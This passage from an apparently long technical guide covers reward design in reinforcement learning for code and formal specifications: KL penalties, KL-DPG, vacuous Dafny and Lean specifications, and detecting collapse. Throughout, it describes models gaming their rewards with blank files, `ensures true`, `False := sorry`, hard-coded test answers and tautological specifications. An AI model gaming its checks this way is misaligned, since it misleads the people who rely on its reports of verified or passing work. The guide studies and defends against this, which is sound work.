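The fraction a(x)/q(x) in the third step prevents common programs from becoming ever more common. Suppose one-line functions make up 10% of the original model's output but 40% of the sampling model's. They appear four times as often, but each gets only about a quarter of the weight, so their total influence on the update is the same as if the original model had generated the samples. With an ordinary reward for compiling, their influence would quadruple.

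KL-DPG also measures distance from the target in the opposite direction from a KL penalty. Using a KL penalty amounts to minimising KL(π‖p_β), which averages over programs that the policy writes, so it increases little if the policy never writes some of the target's programs. KL-DPG minimises KL(p‖π), which averages over the target's programs and becomes very large if the policy almost never writes some of them.

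With KL-DPG, the functions' syntax trees also shrank only slightly. The policy became a little better at predicting human-written functions it had not seen, and its code had fewer violations of Python's style guide per character.

This version worked only without a prompt. Z is the original model's pass rate, which differs from prompt to prompt. Using a single value would give too much influence to prompts where most programs pass. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) instead estimated Z separately for each prompt from a batch of samples. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model to complete Python functions from their names and arguments. The compile rate rose from about 40% to about 65%, while length and syntax-tree size stayed close to the original model's.

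A third of the functions still failed to compile, which reflects the main drawback of minimising KL(p‖π). A policy can cover everything in the target and still leave a lot of probability on programs outside it. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore generalised the method with a setting that moves gradually between KL(p‖π) and KL(π‖p). Their model solved the most problems within 256 attempts at the KL(p‖π) end, and matched GRPO on first attempts at the KL(π‖p) end.

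They also point out that KL-DPG becomes ordinary training on filtered samples if the original model generates all the samples. This suggests a simple precaution against compounding in self-training, drawing every round's samples from the starting model instead of the latest one. However, the training set will then never include a solution that only the improved model could have found.

### Alternating with ordinary training

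In a 2021 paper on generating functions that compile, Korbak and colleagues objected that ordinary KL penalties do not explicitly define the best policy, and that the reward and the penalty are often hard to balance, which makes training unstable.

The formula for p_β resolves the first objection, and Korbak helped to publish that answer a year later. The second objection has some experimental support. In the experiments with prompts, Korbak and colleagues also tried a KL penalty whose weight adjusted automatically during training. The penalty was too weak for code generation, where the model wrote longer functions with simpler syntax and a lot of repetition. In translation and summarisation it was too strong, and the model stayed so close to its starting point that it barely improved.

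Wang and colleagues had the same concern about balance when they designed CompCoder. Their reward for program t, given input s, is

$$r(s,t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(t \mid s)}{\rho(t \mid s)}$$

where r is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it does not, and ρ is the reference model. They did not look for a better weight. Instead, they relied on CompCoder's alternating rounds of ordinary training on human code to keep the penalty term within a small range.

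Alternating in this way protects against slow drift towards trivial programs better than the penalty does. CompCoder updates its reference model during training, so if the generator drifted slowly, the reference model would eventually drift with it. The human code stays fixed, and each round of training on it makes real functions more probable again.

The results are consistent with this but do not isolate it. Adding the rounds of ordinary training, which also taught the model to recognise code that compiles, raised the compile rate for completed functions from 76.5% with reinforcement learning alone to 83.1%. Similarity to human code hardly changed (64.7 and 64.4). No experiment tested ordinary training without the recognition task, or training without the penalty.

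Some teams deliberately change the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in several stages and replacing the reference model with the current policy after each one. If every stage reaches its optimum, the policy from stage i is the same as the optimal policy under the original reference model with a penalty weight of β/i. In a summarisation task, these resets gave better results than a fixed penalty or one that shrank at the matching rate. According to the paper, this is because each reset keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous stage. This helps only if the region really is good. If the criterion accepts stubs, a reset could make a partly collapsed model the new reference.

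### When the penalty prevents useful change

A penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including improvements. The Prolog study by Pennino and colleagues provides the strongest evidence of this in program synthesis. The table shows the share of problems that their 7-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of four attempts. The trained versions had completed 1,500 steps.

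| Training | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.814 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| The same, plus a reward for reasoning length | 0.780 | 0.856 |
| The same length reward, without the penalty | 0.882 | 0.893 |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty, so removing it raised the score by about 10 points without an example and 4 points with one. On harder versions of the problems, with two extra conditions in each question, the gain without an example was 24 points (from 0.433 to 0.673).

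The paper's claim that the penalty also caused the decline in the second row, where the prompt included an example, is less convincing. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which scored 0.814, so the penalty alone should not lower the score to 0.672. The reward for reasoning length, which was given only for lengths within a fixed range, also reversed the decline while the penalty was still in place. The length reward therefore mattered more than the penalty in that setting.

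In Lisp, which is also uncommon in training data, removing the penalty made almost no difference (0.870 and 0.871 without an example). The researchers suggest that a penalty does the most harm when a model has to change a lot, but their scores barely support this. Without an example, the untrained model scored lower in Lisp than in Prolog (0.572 against 0.637), and it improved more in Lisp even with the penalty.

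The scores also do not show whether the programs improved, because some programs contained the final number instead of computing it and still counted as correct. The researchers saw this often in their smaller models but do not report whether it became more common without the penalty.

### Dropping the penalty when tests supply the reward

Since 2025, many teams have trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential training recipe, omits it for the usual reasons. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which is important when a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, because such a reward is easy to exploit further away. But a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, and a rule that checks the final answer is harder to exploit.

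Experiments give this argument moderate support:

- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared a weight of 0.001 with no penalty in the second stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model. With the penalty, the policy quickly moved back towards the reference model, undoing the change from the first stage. The team removed the penalty from all the models it released.
- *AGPO* (2026) tried weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems. First-attempt accuracy was slightly higher without the penalty on all five benchmarks, for example 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% on one set of competition problems. However, performance declined when training without a penalty continued for hundreds of steps. The method also learns mainly from wrong answers, which the paper gives as the reason it can do without a penalty.

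In other experiments, however, the penalty helped. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about videos easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. In program synthesis, *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small model to write database queries. It compared a run with no penalty to one with a weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. The run with the penalty ended with accuracy about 2 points higher. Without the penalty, the model's outputs lost most of their variety within 40 steps and its accuracy stopped improving.

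Answer length could explain why a weight of 0.001 can hold back a reasoning model when, in theory, a weight of 0.01 barely limits the pass rate. The divergence adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so a model whose change in style adds an average of 0.1 per token has a divergence of 1,000 over 10,000 tokens. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty is 1 point, equal to the reward for a correct answer. A model that switches entirely to a blank file, which it originally wrote 2% of the time, has a divergence of only 3.91 and a penalty of 0.004. The same weight can therefore seriously impede long, useful reasoning while barely discouraging a short, useless program.

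For this reason, a KL penalty is a poor substitute for a criterion that rejects null programs. The experiments that support dropping it all used rewards for correct answers, which a blank answer cannot earn. They therefore provide little evidence about training on "runs without an error", where the penalty may be the only thing discouraging blank files. When the tests reject every null program, a designer can reasonably start with a small penalty and reduce it to zero, as in *ReToolSQL*, or leave it out if the model has to learn something very different from what it already does.

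## When the generator also writes the specification

Formal verification proves that a program is correct instead of testing it on examples. A *specification* states in a precise language what the program should do, and a tool called a *verifier* tries to prove that the program meets it for every allowed input. A program that only stores the answers to two tests cannot pass a good specification, because the proof must also cover all other inputs. But the proof covers only what the specification states, so a generator that writes the specification can earn a reward for verified code by requiring almost nothing of the program.

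### Why an empty claim always verifies

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```dafny
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Each line that starts with `ensures` is a *postcondition*, a claim about the result. Replacing both postconditions with `ensures true` would make Dafny accept any body that terminates and cannot crash, including `m := 0;`.

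A line that starts with `requires` is a *precondition*, which limits the inputs that the claim covers. A contradictory precondition makes even an absurd postcondition verify:

```dafny
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires a > b && a < b
  ensures m == 1000
{
  m := 0;
}
```

No pair of numbers meets this precondition, so there is no input for which the method has to return 1000. In general, the verifier proves that

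$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, y)$$

for every input x and the output y that the program produces. An implication is true whenever its left side is false or its right side is true. A *vacuous specification* uses one of these two routes, so every program, or nearly every program, satisfies it.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the problem using two sets of input-output pairs: P, the pairs that the program can produce, and S, the pairs that the specification allows. Dafny proves that P lies inside S but does not check how much else S contains. Under `ensures true`, S contains every possible pair. The paper calls a specification *complete* if S contains nothing outside P.

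Empty specifications also harm the rest of a project. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using the called method's specification, not its code. If the only postcondition of `Larger` is `true`, Dafny cannot prove anything about its result in the methods that call it.

### Mathematical statements that compile but mean nothing

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to translate mathematical problems from English into the proof language Lean. The model writes only the statement of a theorem, and the keyword `sorry` stands in for the proof. The theorem's hypotheses correspond to a precondition and its conclusion to a postcondition.

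The reward is 1 if the statement passes two checks and 0 otherwise. In the syntax check, Lean's compiler has to accept the statement. In the consistency check, another language model judges whether the statement means the same as the original problem. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty on 859 problems and no reference translations.

They also trained models with each check alone. The table shows the results on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

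| Reward | Passes syntax check | Passes consistency check | Passes both | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check only | 100% | 0% | 0% | One simple, irrelevant statement, repeated |
| Consistency check only | 0.3% | 74.7% | 0% | The problem's own words |
| Both checks | 35.6% | 57.1% | 26.2% | Attempts at a translation |

One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of complex function is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model trained on syntax alone answered:

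```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The theorem has a relevant-sounding name, but its statement is just `False`, which has no proof. It compiles because the compiler accepts `sorry` in place of a proof. If the reward had also required a proof, the model would presumably have switched to stating `True`, which is trivial to prove.

The model trained on consistency alone copied English sentences from the problem, which matched the problem perfectly but were not Lean code. Only the combined reward produced useful translations, raising the share that passed both checks from 4.0% before training to 26.2%.

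Even this reward does not rule out vacuous statements. The paper's example from the model trained with both checks has a hypothesis that begins as follows:

```lean
∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧ ...
```

This hypothesis requires every set of complex numbers to be open. A set containing a single number is not open, so no function satisfies the hypothesis and the theorem is vacuously true, like the method with the contradictory precondition. The statement should have "if U is open, then" in place of "U is open, and". A designer could look for such mistakes by having an automatic prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

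The consistency judge also makes mistakes. To test it, the researchers had a language model alter correct statements so that they no longer matched the problem. DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in training, rejected 98.6% of the altered statements for school-level problems and 93.5% for ProofNet. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weaker judge used for evaluation, rejected only 79.7% for ProofNet. At that rate, it would reject eight wrong statements in a row only about 16% of the time (0.797⁸), so sampling eight statements and choosing any that it accepts would often let a mistake through. The researchers therefore give the judge only the first sample that compiles.

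They also checked whether their model had learned to fool the judge. In a manual review, people accepted 39% of the trained model's statements, while the evaluation judge accepted 50%. For an existing model trained without this reward, the figures were 25% and 37%. The judge was too lenient by a similar margin in both cases (11 and 12 points), which suggests that training had not taught the model to exploit it.

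In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reward a final statement for passing the same two kinds of check. They tested language-model judges on 859 statements labelled by experts, and the best judge was right 85.8% of the time. The experts also found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements for the school-level problems and 38.5% of those in ProofNet.

A perfect judge would therefore accept only 61.5% of ProofNet's own translations. In the FormaRL tests, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.8%. If both studies used the same version of ProofNet, at least 15% of its translations were both wrong and accepted by DeepSeek-V3.

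### Requiring more than a reference specification

Comparing a new specification logically with an existing one measures its strength more precisely. In *Re:Form*, a separate project despite the similar name, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a Dafny program without its specification and trained them to write one.

At first the reward depended only on whether the output compiled and verified. The share of specifications that verified rose, but their quality kept falling. The model wrote trivial clauses and left out ones that Dafny could not prove. Each clause is another chance for the proof to fail, so this reward favours short specifications.

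The researchers then added a reward for specifications that are at least as strong as a reference. Dafny has to prove two implications:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\text{new}}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\text{ref}})$$

The first means that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second means that, on those inputs, the new postcondition forbids every result the reference forbids.

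Suppose the reference for `Larger` has no precondition, and its only postcondition is that m is at least a and at least b. The contradictory precondition fails the first test because it excludes all inputs. The specification `ensures true` fails the second because it allows a result of 0 for the inputs 3 and 5. A specification that keeps the reference's postcondition and adds that m equals a or b passes both tests. It earns the reward even though it is stronger than the reference, so the model can improve on its training data.

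With this reward, quality stopped falling, and the share that verified dropped slightly. The researchers tested their largest model on 300 harder programs, each chaining several functions together. It wrote a specification that verified for 14.0% of them, compared with 8.3% for the same model after supervised training alone. For 7.7%, the specification was also at least as strong as the reference, up from 4.7%. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 63.8%, but it amounts to about 23 programs instead of 14. Among the specifications that verified, the share at least as strong as the reference hardly changed, from 57% after supervised training alone to 55% with the reward. The reward seems to have kept specifications from getting weaker without making the typical one stronger.

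This method needs a reference specification for every program, and the references came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can itself write weak specifications. All specifications that imply the reference also get the same reward.

The SpecRL paper illustrates both limitations with a method called `findItem`, which reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification guarantees only that a match exists whenever the method returns true, so a method that always returns false would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's added that the method must return true if the first item matches. The resulting specification is stronger than the reference and receives full reward, but it still allows a wrong answer whenever the match comes later in the list.

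### Counting the wrong outputs that a specification rejects

In *SpecRL*, Huang and colleagues measure strength with tests instead of a reference. They prepare the tests before training:

1. A language model suggests inputs for the program.
2. The program runs on each input to produce the correct output.
3. The language model suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow.
4. Another model looks for gaps in the tests and requests more where needed.

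The score is the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. The table shows four tests for a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one covers all arrays and also requires the result to be one of the elements, if there are any.

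| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Empty array | −1 | 99 | Allows it | Allows it |
| **Score** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** |

Dafny can verify both specifications, but they get different scores, and the model can still raise its score by covering the empty array. For `findItem`, the reference specification rejects two of eight wrong outputs and the stronger version rejects five. A specification that requires the output to be true exactly when a match exists rejects all eight.

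The full reward gives 0.05 for an answer that contains Dafny code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verification and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs rejected. An answer gets zero if its specification is obviously vacuous, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, or if it changes the program or tells Dafny to assume something without proof.

Without the rule for vacuous specifications, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. Suppose all serious attempts compile, a share v of them verify, and the verified ones reject half the wrong outputs. Serious attempts then earn an average of 0.20 + 0.55v, which exceeds 0.50 only if v is above about 55%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a verification rate of 1.7% on the main test set, so vacuous specifications would have earned far more reward than serious ones.

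A rule that matched only these exact phrases would miss equivalents such as `ensures m == m`. It is safer to withhold the verification reward from any specification that rejects none of the wrong outputs.

Here are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
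| Supervised training only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Added reward like Re:Form's | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Added SpecRL's reward | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

SpecRL's reward did best even on the measure in the last column, which the Re:Form-style reward targets directly, though only by 21 programs to 18. The researchers' explanation for the higher verification rate is that a stronger specification for one method gives Dafny more information when it verifies the methods that call it.

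They also removed parts of the reward and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model again. These figures are for a single attempt.

| Reward | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| Without the wrong-output tests | Below 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Without verification | Below 1.7% | 29.4% |
| Supervised training only | 1.7% | 17.8% |

Without the reward for verification, the model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs than in any other setting, but fewer of the specifications were true of the program than before reinforcement learning. The extreme case is `ensures false`, which rejects every output, correct or wrong. The average rejection score was 22% although only 4.4% of the specifications verified, so the score must also count specifications that failed verification. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good specification unless the specification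 also verifies.

The researchers spent only about $250 on language model fees to build about 58,000 tests for 5,002 programs.

### Loose specifications in the training tasks

A generator can also exploit a specification it did not write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for fixed specifications. The tasks were Dafny translations of problems from APPS, the set of programming problems used to test PPOCoder. A verified program earned a reward of 1.0, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. A program earned nothing if it changed the specification or used a command that switches off verification.

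The average reward on 265 validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. To reach that peak, the model must have written verified programs for at least 53% of the tasks, so partial credit for compiling cannot explain much of the increase.

Tan then examined the model's answers to five validation tasks throughout training. The amount of code fell sharply early on, and the answers soon settled into short, repeated forms. Tan identified three patterns:

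| Pattern | Example | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Loose postcondition | A packing task promises only that the result is not negative | Returned 0 |
| Answer contained in the specification | A task about the area of a farm includes a function that computes the area | Called that function |
| Partial credit for compiling | Code that fails verification still earns 0.1 | Reused a template that compiles |

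These patterns differ in how much they matter to a user. A program that returns 0 for the packing task is useless. One that calls the supplied function gives the correct area, but the model learns almost nothing from the task. Five tasks are too few to estimate how common each pattern was.

Tan's first remedy was to filter the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated a larger collection of 2,334 tasks on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the answer the specification revealed and how difficult the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. Only 29% of the APPS tasks passed, compared with 58% of the others, although some may have been removed for being too easy.

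On the filtered tasks, the validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A lower reward is expected after removing the easiest ways to earn it. But the later decline suggests that the remaining tasks were so hard that the model seldom got a useful signal.

Tan next used a model with 30 billion parameters and gave it up to four attempts per task, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. Success on attempt t received a reward of 0.75^(t−1), and changing the specification or bypassing verification now carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of validation tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. Tan compares this with the 9.7% average reward from the earlier run, but that run used a smaller model and allowed only one attempt. The larger model's starting point of 5.4% is a fairer baseline.

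Most of the improvement came from better first attempts. In the recorded validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes needed only one attempt. In the training runs where the first attempt failed, the model's later answers became empty or nearly empty edits 52.5% of the time. In one case, the first attempt was a serious program with a loop that Dafny could not verify, and the next three attempts were almost blank.

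The partial credit may have contributed to this, since a blank body that compiles earns the same 0.1 as a serious program that fails verification. But two of the three blank answers in that case did not compile, so partial credit cannot be the whole explanation.

### Closing shortcuts without losing the training signal

Fewer specifications pass when the checks are stricter. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the checks strict and still give useful feedback on failures. They trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to write Lean specifications from plain-language programming problems.

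Lean specifications are hard to test because they can cover infinitely many values, as in "no valid answer is smaller than this one". AUXSPEC therefore requires two versions of each postcondition. One states the condition in the clearest mathematical form, and the other can run on a particular input and output. Tests run the executable version on both correct and wrong outputs. A separate theorem states that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. The training reward does not require a proof of this theorem, but the researchers later proved it for 99.2% of the specifications that passed all the checks.

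The reward depends on the first stage that a specification fails:

| First stage failed | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct format | 0 |
| Compiles | 0.1 |
| Passes the tests | 0.2 |
| Leaves the supplied tests unchanged | 0.1 |
| States a condition instead of an algorithm | 0.1 |
| Passes a language model's review of its overall quality | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

The reward deliberately falls after the test stage because a specification can pass all the tests by repeating an algorithm that computes the answer. The researchers call such a specification *tautological*. It can reject wrong outputs, so it is not vacuous, but it does not independently describe what the program should achieve. With a reward of 0.1 for this failure, tautological specifications had a negative average advantage in every group. When the researchers recalculated the rewards with 0.3 instead, these specifications got a positive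 advantage in groups where nothing passed every stage.

The staged values matter because many groups contained no successful specification. Before reinforcement learning, the two models succeeded on only 10.1% and 18.7% of the test problems in a single attempt. During training, 47% of the smaller model's 16-specification groups and 37% of the larger model's contained none that passed every stage. A pass-or-fail reward would have wasted these groups, but the staged reward still distinguished between better and worse failures in 86% and 88% of them.

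A pass-or-fail reward would also give no signal in groups where every specification passes. With those groups included, it would have given no signal in 49% and 41% of all groups, compared with about 9% and 8% for the staged reward. These figures come from rescoring samples from the finished runs. The researchers did not train a model with the pass-or-fail reward, so its effect on the final result is unknown.

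They added a rule for each shortcut that the stages would otherwise reward:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Writing a test that always passes, such as `#guard true` | Only tests that use the model's own definitions count, and too few tests earn 0.1 |
| Treating the tested inputs as special cases or copying their answers | Reward of 0 |
| Changing the expected output of a supplied test | Reward of 0.1 |
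| Returning a faulty specification unchanged when asked to repair it | Reward of 0 |
| Using a placeholder such as `sorry` or an invented axiom to make code compile | Not allowed |

Rules like these are easiest to write for shortcuts that a program can recognise. AUXSPEC uses language-model judges to recognise tautological specifications. In a 150-step run of the smaller model without judges, these rose from 1.9% of the test samples at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. By the end of the run, the reward accepted about 85% of the model's specifications, but only 20.0% met the full criteria on the test problems, down from 35.8% at step 100.

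Many of the specifications restated the tests in the prompt, much as a program can store the answers to its tests. On a separate benchmark, 88.4% of this model's specifications passed when the prompt included the tests, but only 52.0% passed when it did not.

The judges alone were not enough either. When the reward used the judges without running the tests, the model had a success rate of 24.3% after about 4,100 training problems, compared with 34.9% for the full reward.

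With the full reward, single-attempt success rates reached 58.6% and 65.7%, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model tested. The researchers then reviewed 100 specifications that had passed every check and found 90 correct. All ten errors were in the preconditions, which define valid inputs, so preconditions need as much scrutiny as postconditions.

### Trying null specifications

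A sound verifier can still accept an empty claim, so the strength of a specification needs a separate check. A designer can test a reward with deliberately bad specifications, just as with null programs. The table shows such tests for the correct version of `Larger`. The wrong-output tests all use the inputs 3 and 5, and the reference is the pair of postconditions given at the start.

| Specification | Verifies | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
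|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | Yes | None | No |
| `requires a > b && a < b` | Yes | None | No |
| `ensures false` | No | All | Yes |
| `ensures a == 3 && b == 5 ==> m == 5` | Yes | All | No |
| `ensures m == (if a >= b then a else b)` | Yes | All | Yes |

`ensures false` gets the highest score on both measures of strength, so a specification should earn reward for strength only after it verifies. The fourth specification covers only one input. Tests with other inputs would reveal this, provided the model cannot see those tests. The last specification repeats the program. That is acceptable for a method this short, but a specification that repeated a long program would also repeat any bugs in it.

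A specification written to fit existing code has the same weakness even if it does not copy the code. SpecRL runs the program to get the outputs it treats as correct. If `Larger` returned the smaller number by mistake, the highest-scoring specification would require it to return the smaller number. AUXSPEC can avoid this because its tests come from a separate reference solution and its judges read the original problem.

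Yan and colleagues tried their trained model on six programs based on common bugs. In three cases, the model's specification described the intended behaviour, so Dafny could not verify the buggy program against it. Users would want such specifications, but a reward for verification would score them below `ensures true`. If the aim is to catch bugs, the training programs should be known to be correct, or the model should write the specification from a description of the task without relying on the code.

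## Detecting collapse during training and recovering from it

Neither the null-program test nor a rising reward can rule out a collapse, so during training the designer also has to evaluate the programs with tasks and tests that the reward doesn't use.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the generator. Before training, the designer sets aside a fixed group of tasks with hidden tests, perhaps 100 of them. At each checkpoint the generator writes eight programs per task, and a script records five measures:

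- **Program length.** The script records the median number of lines and also the length of the shortest tenth, because a collapse that begins on a few tasks appears there first.
- **Syntax-tree size.** The script records the median number of nodes.
- **Share of empty or constant programs.** A program is constant if it prints the same thing for several inputs whose correct answers differ.
- **Number of distinct behaviours.** The script runs the programs that fail the hidden tests on the same inputs and counts the different sets of outputs. A blank file, a stub and a program that hides its errors are three texts but only one behaviour. Correct programs all behave alike, so counting them too would make improvement look like collapse.
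- **Hidden-test pass rate.**

Success should be measured on the same tasks throughout training. In *RLVP*, a paper on training AI agents with penalties, Li and Shi (2026) first used a handful of newly sampled tasks. The results varied too much from one update to the next to show a trend, so they switched to a fixed set.

Here is an invented run in which the reward is for running without an error.

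| Update | Reward | Median syntax-tree nodes | Empty or constant | Distinct behaviours | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 60 | 3% | 5.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 48 | 8% | 4.0 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 21 | 35% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 300 | 0.97 | 4 | 88% | 1.2 | 1% |

The sign of collapse is that the reward and the share of empty or constant programs both rise while the hidden-test pass rate stalls or falls. The pass rate alone would give a late warning. It improves up to update 100 because fewer programs crash, but by then the share of empty or constant programs has more than doubled.

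The pass rate can fall suddenly, as it did in one training run in *Beyond Binary* (2026). A fixed, learned reward model scored the programs, and the researchers tracked the pass rate, the share of programs written during training that were correct. For a while the run looked much like runs whose rewards came from executing the code, but after about 190 updates its pass rate collapsed. The researchers think the reward model gave misleading scores to programs unlike those it had learned from.

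Runs that never collapse also need regular checkpoints. The reward in Jing and colleagues' main training run peaked late and then declined, so the last checkpoint did not have the highest reward.

### Measures that mislead

Text-based diversity scores can rise during a collapse, as they did in the 2021 experiment on functions that compile. Several other common measures are also ambiguous.

**Length** can fall as a model improves. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models trained to write programs with proofs shortened their responses from about 3,950 tokens to 1,300, while the share of verified programs rose and the programs remained complete. A response includes the model's reasoning as well as the program, so a designer should measure the program's length separately.

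**Entropy** measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is close to zero when the model almost always writes the same thing. In one of Li and Shi's theorem-proving runs, entropy fell to zero as the model reached full success. On a file-handling task, it fell to zero because the model repeated one useless output, which made all the rewards in a group equal and ended learning. Their software stops a run when entropy collapses, which is sensible as long as someone then checks the hidden tests.

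**Activity** is easy to inflate if it is rewarded. Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter agent for running tests and editing code while it tried to fix bugs. It ended two runs with 6.5 and 11.4 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 1.5 for an agent rewarded only for fixing the bug. Both agents fixed almost no bugs. Li and Shi note that part of the increase follows directly from what they rewarded.

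### Reading failures by stage

Sorting every program by the last stage it reached shows where programs fail, which a single pass rate does not. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, May 2026) demonstrates this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write Python programs for robots. The reward combined grammar checks, a linter, a KL penalty and feedback from a simulator.

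The model was tested on 80 tasks. A Python error stops the program from running. A simulation error means the program tried something physically impossible in the simulated world. The last row of the table is an invented example of collapse.

| Model | Python error | Simulation error | Ran without completing the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 77 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B, after training | 11 | 28 | 27 | 14 |
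| 7B, without this training | 5 | 19 | 26 | 30 |
| Invented collapse | 2 | 1 | 77 | 0 |

The drop in Python errors from 77 to 11 could, on its own, indicate either progress or collapse. So could the rise from 0 to 27 in programs that ran without completing the task, because a robot program that does nothing would probably be counted among them.

The other two columns suggest progress. Successes rose from 0 to 14, which empty programs could not achieve. Simulation errors rose from 3 to 28, and the simulator can only reject an action that a program attempts. So at least 42 of the 80 programs did something. In a collapse, both simulation errors and Python errors would disappear, and nearly all the programs would end up in the third column.

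Calculating the share of programs that pass each stage also helps. After training, 69 of 80 programs were free of Python errors (86%), 41 of those 69 ran in the simulator (59%), and 14 of those 41 completed the task (34%). For the larger model, the shares were 94%, 75% and 54%. The trained model nearly matched the larger model at writing valid Python but was still well behind at completing the task.

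The paper does not describe the 27 programs that ran without succeeding, so some may have been trivial. Reading them, or counting how many commands each one sends to the robot, would show whether they were. Later checkpoints would also help show whether programs are moving from the third column to the fourth, as they do when training is going well, or whether the third column is growing while successes and simulation errors shrink, which means the generator is collapsing.

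New failures can appear at an early stage even while the overall score improves. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic competition problems, first on worked solutions and then with GRPO. Reinforcement learning raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score on 268 test problems from 60.3% to 62.9%. The average number of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 21.9 to 11.8, but syntax errors rose from 0 to 8.3. Perhaps some answers that used to run out of tokens now ended in broken code. The change is small, but the final score alone doesn't show it.

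### Auditing programs by hand

Automatic measures find only the kinds of degenerate program that the designer has described. Someone has to read programs to find other kinds. In a useful audit, a reviewer takes a random sample, compares each program with its task, labels any shortcut, and then runs the program on hidden tests to see whether the shortcut worked.

Wu and colleagues did this for a model trained with reinforcement learning. They read 700 programs, four for each of 175 problems.

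| What they found | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs and outputs from the examples in the problem | 56 | 8.0% |
| A constant or otherwise degenerate guess | 4 | 0.6% |
| No shortcut pattern | 640 | 91.4% |

Of the 60 programs with a shortcut pattern, 59 failed every hidden test. The other also contained a correct general solution, and its leftover stored answers had no effect. The shortcuts therefore added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score.

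The audit does not show that constant guesses were harmless in training. The reward was −2 for code that did not compile, 0 for code that compiled but passed no tests, and up to 5 depending on the share of tests passed. A constant guess that compiles never scores below 0, so it is a safe output when the model has no better solution. The paper reports no matching audit from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether training made such guesses more common.

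The paper reports that 566 of the 700 programs (81%) passed, but its best model scores only 63.4% on the same benchmark, possibly because "passed" has a looser meaning in the audit. This discrepancy does not affect the finding that 59 of the 60 shortcuts failed all the hidden tests.

### How many programs to read

Suppose a share r of all programs is degenerate. A random sample of n programs contains none of them with probability (1−r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

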